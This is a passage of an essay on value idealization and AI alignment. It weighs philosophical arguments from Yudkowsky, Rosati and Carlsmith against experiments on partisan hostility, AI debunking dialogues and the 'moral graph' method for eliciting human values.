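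In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he wants to stop Steve from hurting people. This is a rationalization, and his real motive is hatred. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky supposes we can predict that Fred would be horrified by his earlier plan if he became that person. He concludes that killing Steve isn't part of what Fred wants in the relevant sense.

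Even if Fred learns nothing new about Steve, his hatred loses its influence because he wishes he didn't have it. Idealization could therefore reduce hostility without correcting false beliefs. But this argument wouldn't work if Fred were proud of hating Steve. None of the experiments in the previous sections reported asking participants whether they wished they disliked the other group less, though one survey question would have been enough.

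Yudkowsky considered having the AI extrapolate people's compassion but not their hatred, and rejected this because the programmers would be imposing their own judgment of which emotions are good. He thought that most people probably do wish to be better, but called his evidence for this worthless. He also took seriously the possibility that only 20% of people are nice, or would become so. The other 80% might then agree to a rule that let anyone with enough computing power create and torture innocent minds, because the rule would not harm them.

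### Does the route decide the result?

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), doubt that a fully informed self could give a reliable verdict. Some facts, such as what it is like to live as a refugee, are hard to grasp without experience, but experiences change people. Someone who had lived as a refugee and then as a border guard might see both lives differently from someone who had lived them in the opposite order. Erasing each memory before the next experience would avoid this, but the person would still have to recall all the experiences at the end and somehow compare them.

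Rosati adds that people need certain traits to appreciate certain facts. A man with little empathy might have to become more empathetic before he could understand what his insults do to others. If we change him enough for the facts to have their full effect, he can reasonably ask why the changed man's opinion should count as his own.

How a fact is presented matters too. Velleman (1988) objected to Brandt that a person can vividly picture the same information in different ways, which may move them differently. A table of deportation figures and a story about one deported father can both be accurate, and Brandt's test doesn't specify which the person should keep in mind.

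Even a fixed set of true statements can lead to different results. Suppose Dana's warmth toward a group is 40 degrees, and she refuses to read anything sympathetic about the group whenever it is below 35. An accurate crime report would lower it by 10 degrees, and an accurate story about a kind member of the group would raise it by 10:

- Crime report first: 40 → 30, and she refuses to read the story.
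- Story first: 40 → 50 → 40, after reading both.

Dana ends up at 30 or 40 depending on the order in which she reads the information, although none of it is false. She arguably wasn't fully informed when she stopped reading, but real conversations always stop somewhere, and an AI can influence where by choosing what to mention first.

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues that you can't forever try to approximate the self you would become in ideal conditions. Equally reasonable ways of idealizing you might give different answers, and you would then have to decide which kind of person to be. Yudkowsky partly agrees: he would leave options open where predictions of what our idealized selves would want diverge. He also writes that the result would have no moral authority, so nobody would have to change their opinions to match it.

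### The optimistic argument

Someone who has read about the experiments might reason as follows:

1. Much hostility toward people rests on false beliefs about them.
2. Accurate dialogue can correct many of those beliefs.
3. When people give up such a belief, the hostility that rested on it falls.
4. Full information and good reflection would not create as much new hostility as they removed.
5. Therefore, people's idealized preferences would contain less hostility than their present ones.

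The conclusion is only comparative, so a great deal of hostility could remain. Readers could accept it and still reject Smith's much stronger claim that everyone would agree. The conclusion does need the fourth premise, because facts can make people angrier.

Whether hostility would survive also depends on its kind. Belief-dependent hostility rests on a belief about its target and should weaken if the person gives up that belief, but if the belief is true, better information leaves the hostility in place. Terminal hostility is wanting others to fare badly for its own sake. Correcting beliefs can't remove it, though a wish to be a better person might.

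People can't reliably tell us whether their hostility depends on a belief. Fred sincerely said that he wanted to protect others from Steve, but if someone had convinced him that Steve was harmless, he might have found another justification. A better test would be to correct the belief and then track both the hostility and the reasons people give for it. If the reasons change but the hostility doesn't, the hostility probably didn't depend on the original belief.

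### How much hostility rests on false beliefs?

The earlier experiments suggest that some of it does, but they can't show how much. Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, provide a useful comparison. They chose the treatments from 252 ideas by researchers and practitioners and tested them on 32,059 American Democrats and Republicans. Their measure of dislike combined a feeling thermometer with a choice about how much of 50 cents to give a supporter of the other party. Without any treatment, average dislike was 68.1 on a scale from 0 to 100. Here are some of the effects:

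| Treatment | Change in dislike |
|---|---|
| Video of people bonding despite political disagreements | −10.5 points |
| Text saying that most people in both parties are tired of polarization | −10.2 |
| Videos of relatable people with unexpected views | −9.0 |
| Information about how much the parties' policy views overlap | −3.4 |
| Chatbot that corrected guesses about the parties' positions | −3.3 |
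| Stories of suffering that led opponents to their views | −2.1 |
| Imagining one's own views after a different upbringing | −1.8 |

The chatbot removed about a twentieth of the average dislike. If exaggerated ideas about the other party's policies were the main source of the dislike, it is surprising that the chatbot reduced it so much less than a video of friendly British strangers did. However, one brief correction leaves many other false beliefs in place, and some participants may not have believed the figures. The video may also have corrected an assumption, such as that political opponents can't get along.

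Accurate beliefs about policy can also cause hostility. *Beyond Observational Relationships* reports an experiment in ten Western countries that tested whether thinking about cultural or economic disputes makes people more hostile to the opposing party. According to its full title, policy disputes do cause affective polarization. Two well-informed people may want incompatible laws on abortion or immigration and dislike each other for it.

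### Can accurate conversations correct the beliefs?

This premise has the strongest evidence. Debunking dialogues lowered belief in conspiracy theories even when researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, and part of the effect on belief in antisemitic theories remained weeks later.

But most of those dialogues were about events, such as how the World Trade Center fell. Hostility often rests on beliefs about character and motives, for example that the other side despises people like you or would cheat to win. Those beliefs can't be refuted with an engineering report. Surveys can show what most members of a group say about themselves, but this helps only if people think the answers are honest. The premise also applies only to people who agree to listen.

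### Does the hostility then fall?

Correcting people's beliefs sometimes goes along with reduced hostility, as when debunking improved feelings toward Jews among people who had disliked them. But the loss of belief may not have caused that improvement, so the premise that correcting beliefs reduces hostility is less secure than the claim that conversations can correct beliefs.

A low rating on a feeling thermometer doesn't mean that someone wants to harm the group. Fiorina's *What About Affective Polarization?* quotes the standard wording, which tells people to choose a number between 0 and 50 if they don't feel favourable toward a person and don't care too much for them. He points out that calling such ratings "hatred" is an interpretation.

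People in Voelkel and colleagues' control group disliked the opposing party, but their support for political violence averaged only 10.8 out of 100, and they gave opponents an average of 17.6 of the 50 cents, about a third. Someone can also feel fairly warm toward a group and still be willing to harm it for some advantage, as when a politician with nothing against a district's voters closes their polling stations.

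Researchers could measure a wish to harm more directly by letting people pay to reduce an opponent's earnings, with no benefit to themselves. Some would still do this to punish the opponent for something they believe the opponent's side has done. Offering the choice again after correcting that belief would help separate these people from those with terminal hostility.

### Dislike and the willingness to cause harm

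Voelkel and colleagues also measured support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election, and for violence against the other party. Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced dislike, but only six reduced support for undemocratic practices and five reduced support for violence.

Across the 25 treatments, effects on dislike had a correlation of 0.25 with effects on support for undemocratic practices and −0.02 with effects on support for violence. Academics in the field had predicted 0.46 for both. With so few treatments, the rough 95% intervals are −0.2 to 0.6 for undemocratic practices and −0.4 to 0.4 for violence, so only the violence result clearly contradicts the prediction. Random error in the estimated effects may also have pulled both correlations toward zero.

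Some treatments had opposite effects on different attitudes. The text about people being tired of polarization reduced dislike by 10 points but increased support for undemocratic practices. A video about the collapse of democracy in other countries reduced support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but increased support for violence by 2.3 points.

Dislike is still relevant to politics, though. Treatments that reduced it also tended to make people less willing to vote for candidates from their own party who break democratic rules, less distrustful of people in general, and less reluctant to have friends in the other party.

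In *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) ran five experiments with 12,341 participants that changed affective polarization by as much as it had changed over three decades. This affected people's answers to general questions about personal relationships, but Broockman and colleagues found no evidence that it influenced many political outcomes, such as how people judged information about their own representatives in Congress.

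This may be partly an American result. University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an experiment in nine democracies in which some participants listed at least three things they had in common with their political opponents. This raised warmth toward opponents by 3 to 10 points in six countries. Support for core democratic rights also rose in four of them (the United Kingdom, Poland, Germany and Sweden), but little else changed in the other two, the United States and Italy. Besides making people feel warmer, the exercise may have strengthened support for rights directly, by reminding them that their opponents are ordinary citizens.

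The megastudy's results are more favorable to the optimistic argument for beliefs than for warmth. In one treatment, participants estimated how many of their opponents support undemocratic actions and then saw survey data showing a much lower number. Their own support for such actions fell by 5.8 points from an average of 26.5, or about a fifth, and their support for violence fell by 1.6 points. Another treatment was a video in which partisans learned that the other side was less extreme and dehumanized them less than they had thought. It reduced support for violence by 2.8 points, about a quarter of the average.

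Some willingness to harm opponents therefore seems defensive. People who think the other side is about to cheat may feel entitled to cheat first. Correcting that belief removes a reason to cheat, even if they don't like their opponents any better. But the effects on support for undemocratic practices had almost disappeared two weeks later. Another correction backfired and increased that support. It told people that their opponents wouldn't accept terrible events, such as many Covid-19 deaths, to win an election.

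### People who hate with accurate beliefs

None of the experiments tested whether full information would create new hostility, because the researchers chose to correct errors that made a group look worse than it is. An ideally informed person would also lose false beliefs that make people look better than they are. After reunification, Germany let citizens read the files that the East German secret police had kept on them. Some learned that their goodwill toward a friend or spouse had rested on a mistake, because that person had informed on them.

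Some of the warmth in the existing experiments may also have depended on a false impression, such as the one that agreeing opponents gave in Kim and colleagues' study. Accurate information might have removed that warmth.

Optimists can reasonably reply that people's errors about their opponents don't seem to cancel out. American partisans tend to think the other side is more extreme and hostile than it is, so replacing those beliefs with accurate ones should reduce hostility overall. The best evidence for this is the correction of defensive beliefs, which affected support for real harm after only a few minutes of information. Optimists can add that most people probably want to be fair. Someone who learned that they had hated a person because of a rumour would usually see the hatred as a mistake and wouldn't look for a new reason to keep it.

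None of this helps with a woman who knows exactly which militia killed her brother, why its members did it, and that they would do it again. She has no false belief to correct. More detail could make her hatred worse, and few people would call it irrational. She might hate them less if she learned how the militia recruited its members as children, but she might already know this. The megastudy gives little reason to expect much from explanations alone, since reading about the suffering behind opponents' views reduced dislike by only 2 points. But that was a brief story about ordinary political opponents, and people willing to spend years understanding an enemy may react differently.

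Her hatred may not be terminal either. She might want the militia's members to suffer because she thinks they deserve it, and might stop wanting this if they repented and made amends. In that case, her hostility depends on true beliefs about what they did and a moral belief about what they deserve. None of the experiments address the philosophical question of whether ideal reflection would change that moral belief.

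A man who enjoys his rivals' suffering, and would enjoy it even if they had done nothing wrong, is a harder case. Brandt would ask whether that pleasure came from early deprivation or from attitudes he absorbed as a child, and whether vivid reflection on its origins would weaken it. If nothing weakened it and he had no wish to change, his idealized preferences would include the hostility. The experiments can't show how many people are like him, because someone who is merely fed up with the other party could also rate it zero on a feeling thermometer.

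Rivalry can keep well-informed people hostile even if none of them are cruel. If two communities want to govern the same city according to different religions, each correctly sees the other as an obstacle. Better information might reveal a compromise or confirm that there isn't one.

### When would a conversation count as idealization?

A conversation with an AI can change what people want, for example through flattery or false evidence, without bringing them closer to what they would want after good reflection. The experiments can tell us much about idealized preferences only if the conversations meet some conditions that ordinary persuasion doesn't.

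The most obvious requirement is accuracy, in both what the AI says and what it leaves out. An AI that always tries to weaken a belief, or always tries to increase warmth, has decided the result in advance. The AI should also tell a person when a grievance is justified.

People should also end up with about the same beliefs and feelings whichever side they hear first and whichever model they talk to. In a rough check of this, the first conspiracy experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, the gap between people who had heard opposite sides shrank from about 26 points to about 6 after another model rebutted the false claims. That is encouraging for questions of fact. No comparable experiment has tested whether feelings toward a group converge after people hear the same true facts and stories in different orders.

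Researchers could also return to participants a month later, show them the conversation and the instructions behind it, and ask whether they endorse the change. If many of them felt tricked, that would count against calling the change idealization. Endorsement afterwards isn't enough, though, because someone who has been manipulated may be delighted with the result. This problem is close to Rosati's worry about changing someone until they agree. Asking people beforehand whether they would want such a conversation to influence them helps with it.

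Yudkowsky uses "distance" to describe predictions about what you want. The distance is short if you would readily agree with the prediction once someone explained it, and long if you would find it incomprehensible. Predicting that a man would stop hating his neighbours if he knew they hadn't reported him involves a short distance. An eight-minute conversation can't check the long-distance prediction that he would love all his enemies after a thousand years of reflection.

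People must also be free to refuse to hear the facts, which creates a difficulty because someone who refuses never becomes better informed. But this freedom only limits what others may do to a person, and doesn't settle what the person would want if they listened. Yudkowsky similarly says that in everyday life, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend shouldn't claim to know Fred's real wishes better than he does.

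### A map of values that people judge wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to record moral learning in steps that people can inspect. They contrast this with Yudkowsky's proposal, which in their view treats people as black boxes whose wishes an AI has to guess. They tested their method on 500 Americans chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation.

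Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks for advice. Another is about a boy who won't do his homework, and the third is about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer.

If the participant offered a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked what good thing was behind it, or when the participant had made choices by that value. It then summarized the answers on a "values card", a short list of what the person pays attention to when choosing. For the girl's question, for example, one person might look for ways to help her make her own choice, and another for people with more life experience she could talk to. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

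Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given situation if people who learn to choose by it no longer need the other. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the other, or balance it with something else that matters. To collect such judgments, the researchers had GPT-4 write stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and asked participants whether the person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

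PageRank, which Google originally developed to rank web pages, then picked the leading values. It gives indirect credit, so if some people judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, D benefits from both judgments. In an ordinary vote, the support for A over B would do nothing for D. For the abortion question, the value "Informed Autonomy" rose to the top as the researchers added more judgments. It also came up most often in interviews with people who had had or considered an abortion, although nobody had given their opinions extra weight.

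Afterward, 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, including people whose value others had judged less wise. About 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants, and 70% that they had learned something about others' values. But participants answered these questions right after the roughly 15-minute process, and Klingefjord and colleagues didn't measure hostility before and after it.

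The method also leaves little room for hostility to appear. The interview steers people away from slogans and toward something they cherish, and the questions were about advising a stranger, not treating an enemy. A participant who wanted abortion doctors to suffer would probably have produced a card about protecting the vulnerable. That may be what the participant cared about underneath, as Klingefjord and colleagues would suggest, or the interview may have given them no chance to express the wish for suffering. The lack of hatred in the graph is therefore weak evidence that reflection would remove it.

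GPT-4's stories are another weakness. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people, and they instructed the model to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. A simple check would be to have GPT-4 write an equally good story about the opposite change and show it to a different group. If majorities called both changes wiser, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than anyone's moral learning.

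When they published these results, Klingefjord and colleagues were already training a model on a larger graph to see whether people would prefer talking to it. Other researchers have since tested reflection with AI in a more limited way. In one experiment, a reflective dialogue made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. Researchers could learn more by combining the two approaches. They could interview people who strongly dislike a group about how its members should be treated, let the participants judge each other's values, and then measure whether they still want the group's members to fare badly.

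Klingefjord and colleagues don't expect their method to resolve every conflict. They left out conflicts for which they found no balancing value, about 4% of cases, and ignored one small circle in which the judgments of wisdom contradicted each other. They write that some questions are fundamentally about who wins and who loses, and for those they suggest voting or separate AI models for the different sides.
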